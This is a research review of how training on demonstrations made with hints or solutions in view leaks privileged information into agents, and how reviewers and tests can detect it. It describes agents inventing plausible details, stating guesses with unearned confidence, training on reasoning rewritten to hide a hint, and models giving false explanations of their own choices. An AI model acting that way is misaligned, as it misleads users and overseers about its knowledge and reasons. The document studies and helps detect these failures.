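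| Study | Extra information | What counts as leakage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Worked solution | References to unseen information, with no stated counting rule | Rose over 100 steps |
| Penaloza and colleagues | Tool calls or a summary | Words on a fixed list | No meaningful rise without the hint over 300 steps |
| Lu and colleagues | Reference answer | Traces that identify training records | Mean AUROC of 0.875 |
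| Li and colleagues | One of the model's own correct attempts | Change in the model's predictions when it sees the solution | Lower under their method, by design |

None of these measures would reliably detect an agent that relies on missing information without mentioning it. For example, a customer-service agent might learn to enter an order number straight away by imitating attempts in which the informed copy had the number in its hint. Without the hint, the agent could make up a plausible number and write nothing suspicious. Finding such cases would require checking whether each detail in a tool call had already appeared in the conversation or in an earlier tool reply.

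## Can a model inherit a demonstrator's confidence without its knowledge?

A model can also copy the manner of a demonstrator who knows the answer. It then writes briefly and directly about problems it hasn't solved, with little checking or changing of course. This is harder to detect than an invented order number, which somebody could look up, and the output contains no reference to a hint.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. A model trained by self-distillation correctly worked out that the two digits in each column must sum to 9 and that the digits in the top row must sum to 8. It then ignored the top-row condition when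 counting, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and concluded that all 1,000 grids were valid. The right answer is 45. Trying almost any of the 1,000 grids would have exposed the mistake; with zeros on top and nines below, for instance, the columns add up to 27. The same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tried out three grids before answering and reached 45.

### How a solution in view changes the writing

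Kim and colleagues took 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight reasoning model, solved between an eighth and a half of the time. They had the model answer the problems with different material in its prompt, and counted ten words in its responses that usually signal doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column below divides their counts by the average response length.

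| Added to the question | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The markers of doubt fell by a factor of 21 while the length fell by a factor of seven, so shorter answers account for only part of the drop. Surprisingly, in the second row, a short write-up of the solution raised accuracy to 78%, but the model expressed almost as much doubt as before. Having the answer therefore doesn't remove the doubt by itself. Most of the drop came when the model also had a line of reasoning to follow.

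When the prompt contained a correct solution but told the model to reason from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, the count recovered only slightly, to 31.4.

### Training on those answers

To test whether the style does harm, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers written with the full solution in view. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on 800 correct answers written without the solution in view. AIME24 and AIME25 each contain 30 hard questions from an American mathematics contest, and the other two tests are easier.

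| Accuracy (%) | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| After 800 unguided answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| After 800 solution-guided answers | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every training answer in both sets was correct, so wrong demonstrations can't explain the collapse. The guided answers differ in tone, but they are also about a sixth as long as the others, and some of their steps may make sense only to a reader who has the solution.

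An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of tone. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, told five models to reason "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", with no solution in the prompt, and fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct answers. The same 7B model fell from 50.0% to 30.0% on AIME24, and a 32B model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the 7B model's drop amounts to six questions, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* warns that two random seeds can differ by as much as fifteen points on such tests. Still, all five models got worse. The damage therefore doesn't require privileged information, and putting a solution in the demonstrator's prompt is just one way to produce the harmful style.

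On-policy self-distillation, where the informed copy scores the student's own attempts, did similar harm, cutting the 7B model's AIME24 accuracy by about 40% in relative terms. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. A separate language model counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.4 after reinforcement learning and 9.2 after self-distillation, including expressions beyond the ten words. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solution reduced the decline. Slowly updating the teacher's weights toward the student's made it worse, probably because a more confident student then becomes a more confident teacher.

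### Is the missing doubt what does the harm?

Kim and colleagues tested this by penalising the ten words directly during reinforcement learning, with no informed teacher involved. In the method they used, every token of an attempt receives the same score $A$, called an advantage, which is positive if the attempt did better than others on the same problem. Wherever the model had written one of the ten words, they replaced the score with

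$$\tilde A=\min(A,\,-0.5)$$

Training therefore discouraged each "wait", even in an attempt that reached the right answer. Responses became shorter and less accurate, as under self-distillation, but the decline was milder. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could still express doubt in words outside the list.

This is good evidence that suppressing the words can cause a decline. A control that penalised ten equally common but neutral words would make it stronger, because penalising parts of correct answers might cause a decline whatever the words mean.

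Adding doubt also helps. In the earlier paper, the researchers cut off failed attempts by models that rarely question themselves, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer, although the phrase doesn't point to any error. Some would have recovered without the phrase, but almost none did when restarted without it from 90% of the way through.

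When a model puts a doubt into words, it becomes more likely to check its work, because text that contains "is that correct?" usually continues with a check. This is enough to support the paper's explanation, which makes the stronger claim that an internal doubt can't affect what the model writes next until the model puts it into words. That claim is too strong, since later tokens can draw on the network's earlier internal activations. Many of the checks are wasted. In four reasoning models, only about a quarter of the doubts that arose without a visible error concerned an attempt that was going wrong.

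Other studies complicate the picture. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found a similar loss of accuracy and of doubt words under different controls. But Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, found that the rate of hesitation words barely moved in three models, going from 13.7 to 13.9 per 1,000 tokens in Qwen3-4B, while average accuracy fell by three to seven points and mentions of an unseen solution became more common. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) even reports that doubt words became more frequent during self-distillation, and that wrong answers contained more of them than right ones. (Hard problems invite both doubt and mistakes, so that last comparison doesn't show that doubt is harmful.)

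Self-distillation can evidently lower a model's accuracy without making it use doubt words less often. The loss of those words probably contributed to the drop in accuracy in the models that Kim and colleagues trained, but a reviewer couldn't rule out such a drop just by counting how often a model writes "wait".

### Why chemistry improved and mathematics did not

Self-distillation also shortened answers to chemistry questions, but it raised the scores. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to how varied the problems were. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six kinds, such as balancing reactions or calculating molecular weights, and the test questions were a tenth of the same set. A student trained on hundreds of molecular-weight questions has little need to check whether it chose the right method. The mathematics training used 14,000 varied problems, and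 the tests were contests the model hadn't trained on.

They tested the explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to lower even the training score. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, answers instead grew longer and more tentative as the training set became more varied.

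On contests outside the training set, self-distillation hurt performance most when the training set was smallest, even though narrow training looked best on familiar problems. A developer who tested only on questions like those in training would see a faster and better model.

Whether self-distillation raises or lowers accuracy seems to depend more on how familiar the questions are than on their subject. After self-distillation on the full mathematics set, the same Qwen3-8B model's accuracy rose from 67% to 73% on AMC23 but fell from 25% to 23% on AIME24. Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar graduate-level chemistry questions in the work by Li and colleagues described earlier. A more direct test would train one model on a narrow chemistry set and another on a broad one, then give both the same new questions.

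### Unsure of the answer, sure in tone

The averaging result described earlier implies that a student of informed teachers should be at least as uncertain as they are on average. Why would it sound more certain than they do?

The result compares the student with its teachers, so it doesn't show how uncertain the student was before training. It also applies to each choice separately, and informed teachers agree on some choices but not others.

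Suppose a question has four answers that seem equally plausible to the student. Before training, the student writes "wait" at some point in its reasoning 20% of the time. A teacher with a solution assigns 97% probability to that solution's answer and 1% to each of the others, and it writes "wait" 1% of the time, whichever solution it has.

| | Student before training | Teacher with one solution | Average of the four teachers |
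|---|---|---|---|
| Each possible answer | 25% | 97% for one, 1% for each other | 25% |
| The word "wait" | 20% | 1% | 1% |

A student that perfectly copies the teachers' average is as ignorant of the answer as before, but it has almost stopped writing "wait". Its uncertainty about the answer is 1.39 nats, compared with 0.17 for each teacher. Its uncertainty about writing "wait" falls from 0.50 to 0.06 nats, the same as the teachers'. The theorem holds in both cases. The student picks one of four answers more or less at random and states it as confidently as the teachers do.

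This is the same effect that makes "reference solution" survive averaging, except that here the teachers share an omission. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) expresses the teacher's preference for a token $y$ as

$$\log\frac{P(y\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{P(y\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the solution and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. The value is positive for tokens that the solution makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. In the example, "wait" gets $\ln(0.01/0.20)$, or about −3, under every solution. An answer gets a positive value under one solution and a negative value under the other three.

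Measurements of uncertainty mix the two kinds of choice. Kim and colleagues found that the 7B model's average uncertainty about its next token fell from 0.378 to 0.248 during self-distillation. Doubt words alone can't explain this drop. The model is unusually uncertain where they occur (1.34 on average), but they are so rare that deleting them all would lower the average by only about 0.01. The student must also have become more certain elsewhere, or stopped writing the exploratory passages where uncertainty is high. Some of this may be real learning, since a student can work out part of a mathematical solution for itself. The averaging theorem also assumes that the loss is the forward KL divergence, and these runs used a different loss.

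Uncertainty was higher in the self-distillation runs by Hossain and colleagues, where it reached 0.70. But only their teacher had its reasoning mode on. This difference in mode alone produced 55% of the divergence between teacher and student, while the content of the solution produced 30%. Their student may therefore have been uncertain mainly because it was learning to write in a more exploratory style, and less because it was averaging over hidden solutions. Kim and colleagues used the same mode for teacher and student.

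Neither figure measures how many different approaches a model can still find. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites an experiment by Nicolicioiu and co-authors in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%. However, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, even though the self-distilled model's next-token uncertainty was higher than that of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

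### Confidence stated as a number

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer by stating their confidence as a number, such as "Confidence: 0.85". A teacher that has seen a correct solution should put this number near 1 whatever the solution is, so averaging over solutions keeps it near 1, just as it preserves the absence of "wait".

After one form of self-distillation, Qwen3-8B's mean stated confidence rose from 0.897 to 0.972 on science questions and from 0.971 to 0.996 on tasks that required choosing software tools. The model was badly overconfident, since its accuracy was 49.1% on the science questions and 67.6% on the tool tasks.

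Zhang and colleagues say that this training made overconfidence worse, but their figures don't support that if overconfidence means the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On science questions, the gap shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points because accuracy rose more than confidence, and it shrank in every other comparison in the same table. Stated confidence did become much less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On the tool tasks, a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of pairs before training and 8.5% after. Most pairs were presumably ties, with the model giving nearly the same figure to everything.

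They then replaced the confidence figure, both in the text the student trained on and in the teacher's prompt, with the student's actual success rate over several attempts. They left the teacher's guidance on the rest of the answer unchanged. The student's mean confidence on the tool tasks fell to 0.699, within a percentage point of its accuracy, which did not drop. This supports the idea that the student had taken its certainty from the teacher and could learn from the solutions without copying that certainty.

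### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Human demonstrators also have privileged information when they know things the model doesn't. Suppose an annotator writes that an obscure poet was born in Lyon. If the model already knows this, fine-tuning teaches it to report what it knows. If it doesn't, it can't infer "Lyon" from the question, and can only learn a habit of naming a town without hesitation when asked about other obscure poets. This was the early argument for why fine-tuning might teach models to make facts up. It is also a case of averaging, because the model that best imitates the annotator spreads its guesses over plausible towns, then names one as confidently as the annotator did.

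Experiments in 2024 supported parts of this. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and co-authors found that models may learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that fit what they already know, and that the unfamiliar facts, once learned, can increase errors about things the models used to get right. Ghosal and co-authors found that fine-tuning on widely known facts tended to give better factual accuracy than fine-tuning on obscure ones.

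*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises the result closest to the original argument, which comes from 2024 work on questions that models can't answer. The fine-tuned models' replies imitated the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in their training data. If those answers are confident and specific, the model will give confident, specific answers to questions beyond its knowledge. By the same logic, training it on unfamiliar examples answered with "I don't know" should lead it to give that reply when it can't answer.

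Later work points to a second mechanism. The same paper describes a 2025 finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested what makes new facts interfere with old ones. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The effect disappeared when the new place had a name like "Loc_fcfb42", even when the model learned many new facts.

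Interference between similar names can explain that difference, but a learned habit of bluffing can't easily do so, because the model knew nothing about either place beforehand and practised asserting a location for both. The paper also reports fewer such errors when training kept the model's outputs close to its earlier ones. It calls this self-distillation, though the purpose here is to preserve what the model knew, not to pass on a hidden solution.

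The experiment measured damage to facts the model already knew, while the early argument was mainly about questions it could never answer. Both mechanisms may operate, but only the habit of bluffing on such questions is inherited confidence in this section's sense. Bluffing also doesn't require an informed demonstrator. Kalai and co-authors (2025) argue that language models, like students taking a test, have an incentive to produce plausible falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty. A confident invention alone is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from somebody who knew more.

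## What can a reviewer find in demonstrations and transcripts?

Demonstrations are easier to judge than a finished model's output, because the people who made them usually know what the demonstrator could see. A reviewer can compare that with what the learner will see and look for steps that can be explained only by information the learner will lack.

A reviewer who checks only that each demonstration reaches the right answer can miss demonstrations that make the trained model worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with a prompt that also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only solutions with the correct answer and trained one copy of the model on each set. On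 a standard test, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1%, almost exactly the same as before training, and the other copy scored 78.9%. On olympiad problems the gap was 27 points. Cutting the unaided solutions to the length of the others made almost no difference, so length doesn't explain the gap.

### Reviewing a demonstration step by step

For each step, the reviewer first reconstructs the learner's input, which consists of the task, the earlier actions and the replies to them, without the hint or anything that came later. The reviewer should use the exact text that training will use, because a training program may cut a long tool reply that the demonstrator read in full.

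The reviewer then asks whether this input justifies the step. A step is justified if the input gives a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. It is a reasonable guess if an uninformed agent would sometimes take it, such as opening one of five files that all look relevant. It is unexplained if it depends on a specific fact that the input doesn't contain.

A reviewer needs to count how often reasonable guesses turn out to be right across the whole dataset. Suppose there are 100 cases with five equally plausible files each, and the demonstrations open the right file first in 90 of them. Each step looks fine by itself, but guessing would have been right only about 20 times.

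Hindsight makes this review harder, because opening the faulty file seems natural to a reviewer who already knows which file it was. *SWE-Trail* (2026), which studies coding agents, addresses this in two stages. A language model first compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and finds where they diverged. A second check then uses only the text before that point, without the outcomes, the later actions, the correct code change or the explanation from the first stage. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) instead uses the correct code change to score demonstrations, and rewards steps that uncover useful evidence "without leaping ahead of what the prefix supports". Knowing the answer helps a judge tell whether a step was relevant, but makes it harder to tell whether the learner could have known that.

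### A file that nobody searched for

Suppose a bug report describes invoices that are sometimes one cent too high. The demonstrator's prompt includes a hint that the fault is in `tax/regions.py`. The demonstrator opens that file first, without searching, then fixes the bug and passes the tests. The learner will train on these actions without the hint.

Coding agents usually start by exploring the code to locate the relevant files. In the workflow that *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard, they then write a script that triggers the bug, change the code and test the change. To find out how unusual the shortcut is, the reviewer can run the same demonstrator on the same bug many times without the hint. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) automates a similar comparison by matching the files and functions that an agent visits with those that the reference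 solution changed. For this example, the reviewer would also have to record which file the agent visited first.

A good review note might read:

> Step 1 opens `tax/regions.py`. At this point the learner has the bug report and a list of top-level folders. Neither points to this file, but the hint names it. Without the hint, the same agent opened the file first in 30 of 1,000 runs, and in 24 of the 218 runs that passed the tests. Step 1 is unexplained. Steps 2 to 6 follow from the contents of the file.

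The note gives a separate rate for successful runs because developers usually keep only those. Runs that open the right file first succeed more often, so filtering for success alone raises the share of such runs from 3% to 11%. If nine in ten demonstrations open that file first, filtering can't be the main reason.

In the note, the reviewer must also rule out simpler explanations for why the agent opened the file. The bug report may contain an error message that names the file. The agent may have seen the file in an earlier search that the reviewer's display cuts off, or it may open the same file at the start of every task. Rerunning the same demonstrator without the hint tests for most of these, because they would also raise the rate at which it opens the file without the hint.

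A strong demonstrator may go straight to the right file without using the hint, because it remembers a public code repository from its own training. If the learner doesn't remember the repository, the step is as unexplained in its training data as it would be if the demonstrator had used the hint.

An unexplained step isn't necessarily harmful. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* trained coding agents on their own successful attempts, some made with a one-sentence hint about what earlier failures had overlooked. One agent then solved 51.2% of a set of real software issues without hints, compared with 44.0% after training on unhinted successes alone. The first file may also matter less than later choices. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,500 attempts by coding agents and found that the choice of files was too coarse to separate successes from failures, but the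 choice of functions helped. A reviewer should therefore ask the same question about which function a demonstration edits.

### Patterns across many demonstrations

Some signs that a model could see the answer, such as stating it early, show very little in one demonstration but are useful across a thousand. Qwen3-8B stated the answer within the first fifth of its reasoning in 47.4% of solutions when it could see the answer, and in 26.6% when it could not. Unaided solutions can also state the answer early because a model can find it quickly and spend the rest of its time checking.

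Lee and colleagues then split the answer-shown solutions by this sign and trained a model on each part. The model trained on the early-answer solutions scored 64.2%, and the other scored 86.2%. Models trained on unaided solutions to the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difference didn't come from the problems.

The sign also predicted damage before any training. Across eight models, those that more often stated the answer early when they could see it later lost more accuracy from training on those solutions (a correlation of 0.96). The predicted loss was 17.4 points for one model from a new family and 24.4 for a small Qwen model, and the observed losses were 17.6 and 29.8. Eight models are a small sample, and the researchers excluded a ninth because both of its trained versions rambled endlessly. The damage did not appear on multiple-choice tests, where the model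 doesn't have to derive an answer.

In programming, the researchers looked for exact fragments of the reference solution in the model's reasoning. Fragments appeared early in the reasoning in 13.0% of demonstrations written with the solution in view and 1.3% of those written without it. Anywhere in the reasoning, the figures were 92.1% and 12.2%. A match alone doesn't prove that the model saw the solution, since about one in eight demonstrations written without it also contained a match. This can happen because short programs often have only one natural way to write a line.

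### Signs in a trained agent's transcripts

After training, a reviewer may have only a record of what the agent saw and did. Four signs in that record are worth investigating, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to a hint or solution that isn't in the input | A phrase copied from an informed demonstrator | The log omits an attachment, or the agent means its own earlier draft |
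| A correct specific detail with no source | Memory of a training record | The agent derived it, or guessed a common default |
| A precise choice with no search before it | Imitation of a demonstrator that knew where to look | The task is easy, or the agent searched earlier in the session |
| The same action again after contrary feedback | Trust in its own first guess | The tool fails at random, or the agent has run out of ideas |

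Correct details can reveal more than invented ones. If an agent gives a customer's real order number when nobody has told it the number, it is very unlikely to have guessed. Either it memorised the record or the number is still somewhere in its input. In both cases, testing the agent on this customer wouldn't show how it handles new customers.

Missing exploration is harder to interpret. *From Patches to Trajectories* picks the shortest demonstration among those that score well enough, so an agent trained that way may search little because its designers wanted it to. Hurried demonstrations also don't always produce short transcripts, so a reviewer who looks only for brevity can miss the problem. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, solutions written with the answer in view were shorter than unaided ones, but the model trained on them wrote longer answers to new problems, averaging about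 17,900 characters compared with 13,900 for the model trained on unaided solutions. It also failed to produce any answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model.

Shu and colleagues found that search loops, in which an agent repeats its actions, were the most stable of their warning patterns, but they were mainly a sign that a task was difficult. A loop is therefore more suspicious on a task where comparable agents don't get stuck.

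### Readers, word lists and model judges

Developers can't read a hundred thousand transcripts, so they search for listed words or ask a language model to judge. A word search takes little compute and gives the same result every time. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) measures leakage by searching for chosen strings, much as Penaloza and colleagues did with "hint" and "secret". *Lie to Me* (2026) searches for patterns that include phrases such as "professor suggests" and "according to the expert", and its author checked the patterns against runs without hints to reduce false alarms.

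When real leakage is rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a model wrote research proposals with a reference proposal in its prompt. With no precautions, every output referred to the reference material. Instructions against this removed most of these mentions, and most of the detector's remaining flags were false alarms. After correcting for those, true leakage was at most 2% under five of the six sets of instructions.

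A model judge can recognise a paraphrase, but its verdict depends on the question it is given. The judge in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) checks only whether a hint to a mathematics problem states the final answer or something equivalent, so it would pass a hint that gives away every step but the last.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares methods for detecting whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint in its prompt, using 10,276 responses in which a model had switched to a wrong answer that the hint suggested. A list of 38 word patterns matched acknowledgments in 74.4% of the responses. Adding a panel of three language models to check the responses without a match raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a separate judge, classified 69.7% as acknowledging the hint.

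The gap was widest when the hint was somebody's opinion. A typical response says that the professor suggested B, and that careful analysis also leads to B. The word list counts this as an acknowledgement. The Sonnet judge tends not to, because the text presents the analysis as the reason. On these hints, the combined method said yes in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. They agreed 56.5% of the time, but two methods with those rates would agree 53.7% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

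$$\kappa=\frac{0.565-0.537}{1-0.537}\approx 0.06$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The choice of method even changed which models looked best. One Qwen model came first of twelve under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet.

Other studies compared model judges with people. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that a model judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time on whether reasoning mentioned a hint. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) searches tutoring conversations for the digits of the answer, then uses a judge to decide whether a match is a real leak. Its judges agreed well with two human annotators, but the researchers had revised the judges' instructions until agreement was high, so agreement may be lower on new material.

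| Comparison | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge and the researchers' labels (Zaman and Srivastava) | Mentions of a hint | 80% |
| Model judge and two annotators (tutoring study) | 30 examples from students | κ = 0.88 |
| Model judge and two annotators (tutoring study) | 30 examples from tutors | κ = 0.81 |
| Combined method and Sonnet judge (Young) | 10,276 responses, all hint types | 73.1%, κ = 0.28 |

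Human judgments are the reference answers in three of these rows, so the figures don't show how often those judgments were right. It is also easier to decide whether a text mentions a hint than whether a hint influenced a choice. A fairer test of reviewers would mix demonstrations made with and without hints, remove the hints, and ask people and models to identify which demonstrations were made with them.

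### Rewriting the evidence

Some developers remove mentions of the hint before training. In *OmniVL-Guard Pro*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to detect manipulated images, videos and news using tools for searching, cropping and zooming. For examples that the agent kept failing, they paired two stronger models. One explored, while the other, the Guider, knew the answer and gave it weak hints, such as a rough region of the image to examine. A third model then rewrote the reasoning, in their example changing "the Guider suggested region X" to "based on visual analysis, region X appears suspicious".

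The rewriting changes the reasoning at each step but keeps the tool calls and their results. The learner trains on both the new reasoning and the old tool calls, including the coordinates of the region. If the manipulation is visible in the full image, the new reasoning may fairly explain why an agent would look there. Otherwise the coordinates still come from the hint, and the learner is trained to report an analysis that nobody carried out. The rewriting also makes the problem harder for a reviewer to find, because a step that visibly lacked an explanation now has a plausible one. A reviewer could test that explanation by giving agents without the hint the same image and counting how often they examine the same region.

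The later quality check is unlikely to catch this. The judge knows the right answer and checks whether the steps are coherent, support the conclusion and include nothing ineffective, but not whether the learner could have known where to look.

Rewritten examples make up about 17% of the 69,323 demonstrations. Another 8% or so contain no hints, but a model that knew the answer discarded every tool call it considered unhelpful during the attempt. These demonstrations may look like unaided exploration, although an agent without that help would have made more wrong turns. The finished agent beat the systems that Shen and colleagues compared it with, including on unfamiliar benchmarks, but those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rewritten demonstrations.

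Deleting the hint from the learner's input has a similar limit. In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a visual reasoning model hints on problems it had failed. They kept the resulting attempts but removed the hints from the training input so that the model wouldn't rely on hints in use. This prevents reliance on a visible hint, but it makes the hint privileged information, and the attempts may still contain choices that only the hint explains.

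Editing the text of a demonstration can help when the text itself contains the bad example. Lee and colleagues took the solutions that stated the answer early and deleted only the line where the answer first appeared, typically 1.4% of the solution. The trained model's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, which closed 83% of the gap to training on unaided solutions. The deletion helped because the early answer was part of what the learner copied. When the learner is a tool-using agent, the choice it copies is often in the tool call, and rewriting the sentence that precedes the call doesn't change that choice.

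*Context-CoT* (2026) avoids most of this clean-up by never showing the demonstrator the reference answer. A separate judge sees the answer, and if an attempt fails, the demonstrator receives only one criterion that the attempt missed. That criterion is still a small hint, but a reviewer can see exactly what it was.

### What models report about their own reasons

A reviewer might want to ask the agent why it opened a file. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested answers to such questions by inserting a sentence into three models' private reasoning. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models almost always included Einstein. The inserted sentence was an instruction to leave him out, either for a mild reason or because of a hatred of humans. Across 50 questions of this kind, the version citing hatred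 cut the share of answers with the expected item from over 99% to between 8% and 26%.

The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. When the reason was hateful, the models acknowledged it in 5.1%, 17.9% and 1.0% of cases, and usually gave another explanation, such as a wish to cover more fields. When the reason was mild, they acknowledged it in 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2% of cases. These rates may be too low, because the reported total of follow-up questions suggests that the researchers also asked about answers that still included the item. Correcting for this would still leave every model below 20% for the hateful reason.

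Written reasoning that omits a hint isn't necessarily false, however. Zaman and Srivastava found that small models left the hint out of their reasoning in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. But the hint often had its effect partly by changing what the model wrote before its answer. Reading more samples sometimes revealed the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

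In all these experiments, the influence was in the model's input, so the model could in principle have reported it. But an agent trained on a privileged demonstrator's actions has no hint in its input. If it opens `tax/regions.py` first because its demonstrators went straight to such files, even an honest account of what it read would leave out the reason.

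## Which tests show that a trained agent uses the missing information?

Testers change what an agent receives and check whether its actions change, because the agent's own account can't establish what drives them. Suppose an agent that trained with hints completes 90% of a set of tasks when it gets the right hint, 40% with no hint and 15% with a wrong one. Another agent was trained on the same tasks but never got hints.

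| Agent | Hint during the test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with hints | Right | 90% |
| Trained with hints | None | 40% |
| Trained with hints | Wrong | 15% |
| Trained without hints | None | 60% |

The fall from 90% to 40% shows only that hints help, as they would help almost any agent. The evidence of harm is the 60% scored by the agent trained without hints. If the two agents differ only in whether they trained with hints, that training lowered the score without hints by 20 points, and the agent will have no hints after training. The 15% shows that the agent follows hints even when they make it fail tasks it can complete alone.

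If the agent without hints had scored 30%, the other three figures would be the same, but training with hints would have helped. Xia and colleagues found such a benefit. Their two hint-trained models averaged 24.6% and 44.2% on six mathematics benchmarks when tested without hints, compared with 21.9% and 41.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't control for training time, since the hints made each training step take about three to four times as long.

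When an agent copies a demonstrator that had privileged information, that information is never in the agent's own input, so testers cannot remove or falsify it there. They can still compare the agent with one trained without that demonstrator.

### Removing the hint

In a removal test, the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the hint, with everything else unchanged. If its success rate is much lower without the hint, its success on those tasks depends on having it. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the rest of the input may already reveal the answer.

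Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Tests on these models show how much the choice of tasks matters. The testers remove an input the robot is supposed to use. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave two such models an empty instruction on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Success rate | Object tasks | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks |
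|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 99.2% | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, empty instruction | 96.0% | 58.0% | 12.0% |
| π0.5, with instruction | 92.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| π0.5, empty instruction | 22.0% | 62.0% | 6.0% |

Without the instruction, both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 failed the goal tasks, because the scene stays the same and mainly the instruction shows what to do. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction in the object tasks, so a tester who used only those tasks would conclude that it ignores language. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports averages of 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 51.7% for π0.5 with language removed, but these averages hide the differences between kinds of task.

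Results can also differ between studies. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the object tasks without an instruction, but it reports a significant drop only on a set of long tasks. The studies may disagree about the goal tasks because they used different trained copies of the model or blanked the instruction in different ways.

Removal can also confuse an agent that has never seen an empty space where the hint used to be. This might explain some of the failures at 40% in the worked example. Testers can check by filling the space with irrelevant text of the same length, or by training another agent without the input. *LangForce* (2026) took the second approach with a robot model on 24 kitchen tasks. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time when trained without instructions and 47.8% when trained with them, so the images contained nearly everything needed for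 those tasks. The model trained with instructions could ignore them and succeed almost as often, but this result doesn't prove that it does.

### Supplying a wrong hint

A wrong-hint test replaces the hint with one that points to a particular wrong answer. If the agent gives that answer more often than it does without a hint, the hint's content influenced the agent's choice.

This influence may not show up in the score alone. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave two general-purpose models 100 problems from a mathematics contest, along with a right or wrong answer attributed to the user's professor. The table gives correct answers as a share of the replies that followed the required format.

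| Hint | GPT-4o | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 97 | 50 of 73 |
| Right answer | 46 of 96 | 67 of 71 |
| Wrong answer | 17 of 90 | 22 of 35 |

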